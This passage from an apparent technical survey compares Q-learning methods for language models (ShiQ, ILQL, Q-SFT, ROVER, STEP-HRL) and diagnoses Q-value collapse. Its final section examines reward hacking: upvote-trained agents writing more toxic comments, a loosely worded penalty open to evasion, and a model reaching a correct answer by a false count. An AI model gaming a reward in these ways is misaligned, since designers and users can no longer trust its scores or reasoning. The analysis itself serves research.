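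Finally, the designer should check the Q-values for ties between valid and invalid moves. A useful measure is the highest logit among the correct moves minus the highest logit among all other moves. With the process reward from Wang et al. and no discount, this difference should approach 1. Ties at 0 between a legal dead end and an illegal jump are expected, and they are harmless because both rank below the correct moves.

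This check needs the raw logits. On a plot rescaled from 0 to 1, like the one in Wang et al., logits of 0.500 and 0.501 would appear as 0 and 1, so a nearly complete collapse could look like a clear preference.

Some test states can't distinguish between policies. For example, if a road leads straight from the current node to the goal, a legal planner and a model that always jumps to the goal make the same move. Wu and colleagues therefore searched for histories in which their candidate policies disagreed, and fixed that set before examining the trained model. They prove that if the model is within a distance ε of one candidate, and every pair of candidates is more than 2ε apart, that candidate is the closest to the model. This identifies the best match among the candidates, but the model may be following a rule that isn't among them.

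### From symptoms to causes

The table lists common symptoms and their likely causes, inferred from the theory and experiments described so far. More than one cause may be present.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is high but few plans are valid | The reward favours a shortcut, a rule or learned scorer is wrong, or the validator can't read the plans | Read the highest-scoring invalid plans and check each part of their reward by hand |
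| Predicted value is high but reward is low | Overestimation, high starting values, or Q-value bias | See whether the gap grows with distance from the goal, then try double Q-learning and lower starting values |
| All Q-values are equal | Q-value bias under an outcome reward, or a model that has never reached the goal | Check whether the shared value is near 0 and whether any training path earned the goal reward |
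| Plans never end | A profitable loop, ties between legal moves, or a goal move with too low a Q-value | Add up the reward for one trip round the repeated part |

When a plan loops forever, a positive total reward over one pass of the loop suggests that the reward is at fault. A total of 0 without a discount suggests tied Q-values or an inflated one that the reward does not correct, and adding a discount may help. The Q-values are wrong if the total is negative, or if it is 0 with a discount and a valid plan would earn a positive reward.

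When the cause of a failure is still unclear, trying a different training method with the same reward can help identify it. In Wang et al., policy gradient produced valid plans with the outcome reward but Q-learning did not, so the fault lay in how Q-learning used the reward. If both methods produce the same illegal shortcut and earn high reward for it, the designer should change the reward.

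## Q-learning on full-size language models

The path-finding proofs apply to a model whose Q-values depend only on the target and the current node. A pretrained language model can use everything it has written so far, and it usually starts reinforcement learning already favoring sensible next tokens. Both differences make the collapse that Wang et al. found less likely. Since 2022, several groups have applied forms of Q-learning to pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some used only an outcome reward and reported no such collapse. But they also changed the Bellman backup, or used tasks where the model can't make illegal moves, so their success has several possible explanations.

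### The equations behind ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues give three reasons why the obvious approach, treating a model's logits as Q-values and minimising the squared Bellman error, works poorly on a large model. First, Q-learning often relies on extra networks, such as a slowly updated copy that supplies the targets, and every copy of a large model uses a lot of memory. Second, the pretrained logits are a bad starting point for Q-values. Third, a reward at the end of a text moves back by only one token per update. If each logit changed independently, a 500-token answer would need 500 updates before its first token received any credit.

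ShiQ maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Write h for the text so far, k for the next token and hk for the text with k added. The Bellman equation is then

$$q(h,k)=r(h,k)+\beta\ln\sum_{k'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(k'\mid hk)\,e^{q(hk,k')/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, and the second term is 0 if the text is complete. This term replaces the usual maximum. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.1 to a token worth 1 and 0.9 to tokens worth 0. The maximum would be 1, but the new term is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. A high value counts for less if the reference model would rarely choose it.

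Every text has a length limit, so Clavier and colleagues can solve this equation backwards from the longest texts. They prove that it has exactly one solution, even without a discount. The best policy then chooses k with probability proportional to π_ref(k|h)e^{q(h,k)/β}. Sampling from this policy would mean running two models, so they rewrite the equation to include the reference probability in the trained model's logits.

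The starting point is still a problem because v(h), the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all tokens, depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. If v is 2.4 for one text and 102.4 after the next token, the Bellman error is 100β, even if every reward is 0 and the reference model is already optimal. Training would push the model to remove this meaningless offset, which could damage the policy.

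ShiQ removes the offset with potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With −βv_ref(h) as the potential, the equation becomes

$$\beta\big[\ell(h,k)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(h,k)\big]=r(h,k)+\beta\big[v_\ell(hk)-v_{\text{ref}}(hk)\big]$$

where ℓ stands for the trained model's logits and ℓ_ref for the reference model's. If the reward is 0 and the two models are identical, both sides are 0 and training changes nothing. At the end of a text the last bracket disappears, which satisfies the rule that terminal states need a potential of 0.

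The last change deals with slow propagation. Adding up this equation along a text cancels the intermediate values of v. For a reward R given only at the end, the loss at position t is

$$\Big(R-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\ell(y_{\geq t}\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\geq t}\mid h_t)}-\beta\big[v_\ell(h_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(h_t)\big]\Big)^2$$

where h_t is the text before position t and y_{≥t} is the rest of it. Every token now learns directly from the final reward. The loss also no longer contains the best Q-value of the next state, the term through which an illegal jump gained credit in Wang et al. On the five-node map (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D), a text that jumps from S to B earns 0, and the loss fits the jump to that 0 instead of to an estimate of what B is worth.

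The guarantee assumes that the training data include every text the reference model could write. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the data would need to include every possible text up to the length limit. No dataset comes close, so in practice ShiQ depends on the network to generalise.

### What the ShiQ experiments isolate

Clavier and colleagues used ShiQ to train Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B on single replies from datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, with one score for each whole reply. ShiQ, which uses each reply separately, earned about as much reward as CoPG, a method that learns from pairs of replies. They then removed parts of ShiQ one at a time. Without shaping, the loss started higher and the model earned less reward. Without the multi-step loss, the final reward did not propagate well to earlier tokens. A version that applied the loss only once per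 reply, at the first token, did as well as full ShiQ. They did not test the step that folds the reference probability into the logits, because of the resources required.

The tool-use test, BFCL-V3, requires a model to call software functions over several turns of a conversation. A program checks the resulting state, so each turn can have its own reward. Trained on 160 examples and tested on 40, ShiQ outperformed multi-turn versions of CoPG and DPO, another method that learns from pairs. Both used only the total reward for a conversation, while ShiQ also used the timing of each reward. Applying the loss once per turn worked as well as applying it at every token, so the gain probably came from the timing of the rewards and not from token-level learning. Removing the shaping hurt performance here too. Clavier and colleagues did not test the version without the multi-step loss on BFCL-V3 because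 the experiments were expensive.

A small grid world shows more clearly why the timing of rewards matters. An agent could collect a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently found both rewards, while CoPG and DPO failed to use the intermediate one. The state recorded whether the agent had already collected the intermediate reward, so the agent couldn't earn it repeatedly.

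### Implicit language Q-learning

The main earlier approach is implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) tested it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. ILQL learns from stored conversations. It leaves the logits unchanged and adds *value heads*, small networks that take the model's internal activations as input and estimate Q(h,k), the value of writing token k after text h, and V(h), which replaces the maximum in the Bellman target.

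ILQL trains V with an uneven squared loss. At a setting of 0.9, the loss counts errors where V is too low nine times as much as errors where V is too high. If two equally common tokens have Q-values of 0 and 1, V settles at 0.9. V therefore approaches the best value among tokens in the data, without using the unreliable estimates for tokens that never occur there. ILQL also adds a conservative penalty like the one described earlier. To generate text, it takes each token's probability from a second model trained to imitate the conversations and multiplies it by e^{β(Q−V)}, where a larger β now gives the learned values more influence.

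The most demanding test was a guessing game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden image. The agent loses 1 point for every turn until a separate model can identify the image from the answers, so delay always lowers its score. Two other versions of the reward also subtract 2 points for certain answers. One penalises "yes" or "no", and the other penalises a longer list of uninformative replies. With the yes/no penalty, ILQL averaged −5.57, compared with −10.85 for plain imitation and −7.48 for imitating only the best conversations. A version of ILQL that averaged over the stored tokens, instead of favouring the best ones, scored −5.91. With the longer list, the gap widened, with ILQL scoring −6.57 and the averaging version −7.63. Approximating the maximum therefore helped here, whereas the maximum led to the collapse in path-finding.

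*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) uses ILQL as one of two ways to learn from a mixture of real and artificial conversations. The other method trains the Q-values on the rewards that followed in the data, without a Bellman backup. The paper's reward is −1 per step until the task is complete, with no discount and a fixed maximum length, so the total reward is minus the number of steps.

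### Q-values as token probabilities

Value heads start with random weights, so they don't directly use what the model has already learned about likely next tokens. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) instead stores Q-values in the token probabilities, using a loss close to the one used in ordinary training on text. If a token in the data has a Bellman target of w, between 0 and 1, the loss gives that token weight w and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over the other tokens.

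Suppose a token follows some text in half of the data and has a target of 0.8. Its learned probability is then about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and dividing by its frequency recovers the Q-value of 0.8. The backup does this division before taking the maximum. Hong and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the learned probability is at most the true Q-value and at least the Q-value times the token's frequency, except for tokens with very low Q-values.

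The model for the text tasks was GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. The earlier value-based method in the table is ILQL for every task except WebShop, an online shopping task, where it is an offline version of ArCHer.

| Task | Reward | Imitation | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 for a winning move, −1 for an illegal one, 0 otherwise | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
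| Wordle | −1 per wrong guess | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −1 per question that isn't a correct guess | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| WebShop | 0 to 1 at the end, for how closely the purchase matches the request | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The chess reward has the same form as the process reward in Wang et al. The chess experiment provides little evidence about pretrained models, because its network, like the Wordle one, started from random weights. The average return doesn't show whether Q-SFT won more games or just made fewer illegal moves. All three methods scored below the 0.21 average of the games they learned from.

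### ROVER and the average over next tokens

In *Conditions under which the failure occurs*, replacing the maximum with an average over all next moves still left the illegal jump from S to B with a higher value than the correct step. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the same average can be enough to choose a correct step when the state is the whole text. Their method, ROVER, estimates how often a model writing completely random tokens would reach a correct answer.

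The proof needs three conditions: writing a token has a predictable result, the reward at the end is either 0 or a fixed positive number, and every text can be reached in only one way. A token's value is then positive exactly when some continuation is correct. A model that always picks the token with the highest value never enters a branch without a correct answer, so it must reach a correct answer. On the five-node map with a limit of three moves, S→A has a value of 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04 and S→B a value of 0. Path-finding in Wang et al. breaks the third condition, because S A B and S B lead to the same state.

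The proof also fails if the environment responds at random, as a website or another speaker might. Suppose one action leads to a state where half of the next actions always succeed, while another gives a 60% chance of success whatever the agent does next. Averaging over the next actions gives the first action a value of 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the agent picks the second, although the first would succeed every time if the agent followed it with the right action. He and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold with tool calls or intermediate feedback.

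For full-size language models, these random-policy values are far too small to estimate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random writing would produce a particular ten-token continuation once in 10^50 attempts. The practical algorithm therefore departs from the theory. It defines a token's Q-value as the change in its log-probability since the model last generated a batch of answers. It gives every token the final reward minus the average reward of other answers to the same problem. The backup adds the average Q-value over the next tokens.

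He et al. used ROVER to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The model averaged 48.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the best policy-gradient method. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, ROVER's lead was narrower, at 36.5% to 35.3%. ROVER also kept more variety in the model's solutions. Given 256 attempts at each problem on three competition benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.8 percentage points more of the problems at least once than it did with the best alternative.

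They also changed the weight of the next-token average in the backup. Removing the average made the answers shorter and much less varied, and the chance of solving a problem within several attempts fell sharply. Multiplying its weight by 5 also hurt performance, because the average then outweighed the reward. The backup therefore helps, although the experiment doesn't show that it works by the mechanism in the proof.

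### Step-level critics for agents

An agent's step is often a whole command, such as "take vase 2 from shelf 6". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-HRL, a system in which a high level chooses subtasks and a low level carries them out. The low level earns a process reward of 1 when it completes a subtask, and the high level earns whatever reward the environment gives during that subtask. The system's *critics*, networks that estimate the value of a whole command or subtask, are trained with ILQL's losses.

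Unlike most of these methods, STEP-HRL deliberately drops most of the history. The low level reads the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary that the model updates. If that summary leaves out something that affects the reward, two different histories share one value, as S A B and S B do in path-finding.

With Mistral-7B, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97.0% of unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 76.9% for the best earlier method. On unseen science tasks in ScienceWorld, it scored 75.2 against 65.1. The critics can't account for all of this improvement, because imitation with the same step-by-step format beat the earlier methods before any reinforcement learning. These results also don't show that forgetting the history is generally safe, because ALFWorld lets the agent choose only from admissible actions and so has no equivalent of an illegal jump.

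### Which feature prevents the collapse

The table compares the methods on the points that mattered in path-finding.

| Method | Reward | What values depend on | How later rewards affect earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al., collapsed run | Outcome | Target and current node | Highest next Q-value |
| ShiQ, single replies | Outcome | Whole text | Reward of the finished text |
| ShiQ, tool use | Each turn | Whole text | Rewards in the rest of the conversation |
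| ILQL, image game | Each turn | Whole text | Near the highest next Q-value in the data |
| Q-SFT, WebShop | Outcome | Whole text | Highest next Q-value |
| ROVER | Outcome | Whole text | Average next Q-value, plus the final reward at every token |
| STEP-HRL | Subtask and environment | Summary and latest observation | Near the highest next Q-value in the data |

Q-SFT on WebShop is the closest to the run that collapsed, since it combines an outcome reward with the highest next Q-value. Its input included the whole text and it started from a pretrained model, and either could explain its success. A robot experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that the pretrained start is less important. They trained a randomly initialised Transformer with a reward only for completing the task, and it picked up an object in 94% of trials, compared with 78% for an older Q-learning method and 44% for imitation.

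The environment better explains the robot's success. A robot arm can't jump from one position to another, and its reward depends on where the object ends up, not on whether every earlier movement was valid. WebShop's reward likewise depends only on the purchase. On the five-node map, blocking illegal tokens also prevents jumps.

Giving the network the whole text should prevent the collapse, for the reason given earlier, if the network uses the relevant part. Every method for text-only tasks in the table except STEP-HRL uses the whole text, up to a length limit. None of these studies compared full and shortened histories under the same reward and backup, or tested a method without a length limit.

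A penalty for leaving the reference model would not restore the missing information by itself. If the Q-values depended only on the target and the current node, the value of moving to B would still be the same from S as from A. But the final policy also includes the reference probabilities, which limit the damage if β is large, as they did under policy gradient. Suppose the total reward is between 0 and 1, and the reference model gives the correct step 50 times the probability of an illegal jump. At β = 1, the final policy would still make the correct step at least 18 times as likely as the jump. At β = 0.1, the penalty offers almost no protection. Clavier and colleagues tried β values from 0.001 to 1.

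Only one of these features, multi-step returns, has been isolated in a study. Clavier and colleagues removed them but kept the full text as input, the length limit and the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The model then learned poorly from the final reward, which they attribute to slow propagation of that reward. They did not examine whether the Q-values of good and bad tokens had become equal, so the result shows that multi-step returns help but not that they prevent Q-value bias.

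### Objections to Q-learning at this scale

Hong and colleagues point to earlier evaluations in which supervised training often beat Q-learning on language tasks. They attribute this to value heads starting from random weights and to squared-error training on targets that keep changing. To test the first explanation, they trained versions of GPT-2 up to five times as large on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL on the larger models, as they would expect if Q-SFT kept more of the pretrained knowledge. But the two methods also use different losses, so this comparison doesn't show which problem matters more.

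Clavier and colleagues object that Q-SFT's guarantee doesn't ensure an optimal policy even in the ideal case. They also object that Q-SFT still needs a slowly updated copy of the model to compute its targets and a second model when generating text. ILQL needs three networks during training and takes about twice as long to train as imitation. ShiQ needs two networks during training and one afterwards.

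Another objection is that policies taken from a value head are unstable. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, chose policy gradient for training code models on stored programs partly because they understood Snell and colleagues to have found this. Snell and colleagues reported a milder problem, which was that choosing tokens from the values alone required careful tuning, and they largely solved it by combining the values with an imitation model. The combined method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.46 across settings, compared with 2.82 when they trained a separate policy from the same values. Zhen and colleagues later trained a policy in much the same way as that unstable version and got good results with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

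Policy gradient training could also become unstable. In experiments by Anand and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model did best after four passes through the data, but by the seventh it solved none of the test problems. Other models also collapsed after long training. The variance of the log-probabilities was below 0.12 in stable runs but exceeded 3,000 in some collapsed runs.

One attraction of the Bellman backup is that it allows a model to learn from text that a different or older model wrote. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is also possible with an outcome reward and no backup. Its method, OAPL, fits the change in a whole answer's log-probability to the difference between that answer's reward and an estimate based on other answers to the same problem. OAPL still worked when the model that wrote the answers was 400 updates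 out of date. On a programming benchmark, it matched a model trained with policy gradient while generating about a third as many answers. Its equation is almost the same as the one in the version of ShiQ that applies its loss once per reply, and that version did as well as the full ShiQ method. For single answers with one final reward, these results give little reason to pass values from token to token.

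### Looking for reward hacking

None of these papers directly measures reward hacking under Q-learning. Clavier and colleagues say that the penalty for diverging from the reference model helps limit reward hacking, but that ShiQ has no protection against flaws in a learned reward. They scored the single replies with a learned reward model, so a higher score could come from better replies or from exploiting the model's mistakes.

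The image-guessing game comes closer, because Snell and colleagues tested each agent on rewards it hadn't trained on. The penalty for a literal "yes" or "no" is easy to evade, since a question answered with "no, it isn't" incurs no extra penalty. The stricter penalty also covers such replies.

| Agent | Literal yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| ILQL, trained on the literal penalty | −5.57 | −8.24 |
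| ILQL, trained on the stricter penalty | −5.42 | −6.57 |

Because the literal penalty was loosely worded, the agent trained on it did worse on the stricter penalty than the agent trained on the stricter penalty. It still did much better than the imitation model on both penalties, so this isn't reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it.

In the same paper, Snell and colleagues trained ILQL to write Reddit comments that would receive upvotes, with less reassuring results. On a separate toxicity score, where 0 means harmless, −5 moderately toxic and −10 toxic, these agents averaged −5.00, while the imitation model averaged −3.51. This could count as reward hacking if the designer had wanted comments that were both popular and civil. Snell and colleagues treat it as specialisation, because the upvote reward was never meant to discourage toxicity. One agent also earned a perfect upvote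 score, but the same model supplied both its training reward and that score, so the score doesn't show what readers would have thought of the comments.

An outcome reward for mathematics can also accept a bad argument with the right answer. He and colleagues show four strategies that ROVER found for a problem about filling a grid with digits, including two that the model trained with policy gradient did not find. One of these two gets the correct answer, 45, by a false count. It counts nine solutions for each top-left digit from 5 to 9 and none for any other digit, although the example grid in the problem has a 0 there. This is like reaching T by an illegal jump. A single example can't show that training made such errors more common. That would require checking the reasoning in correct answers from before and after training.
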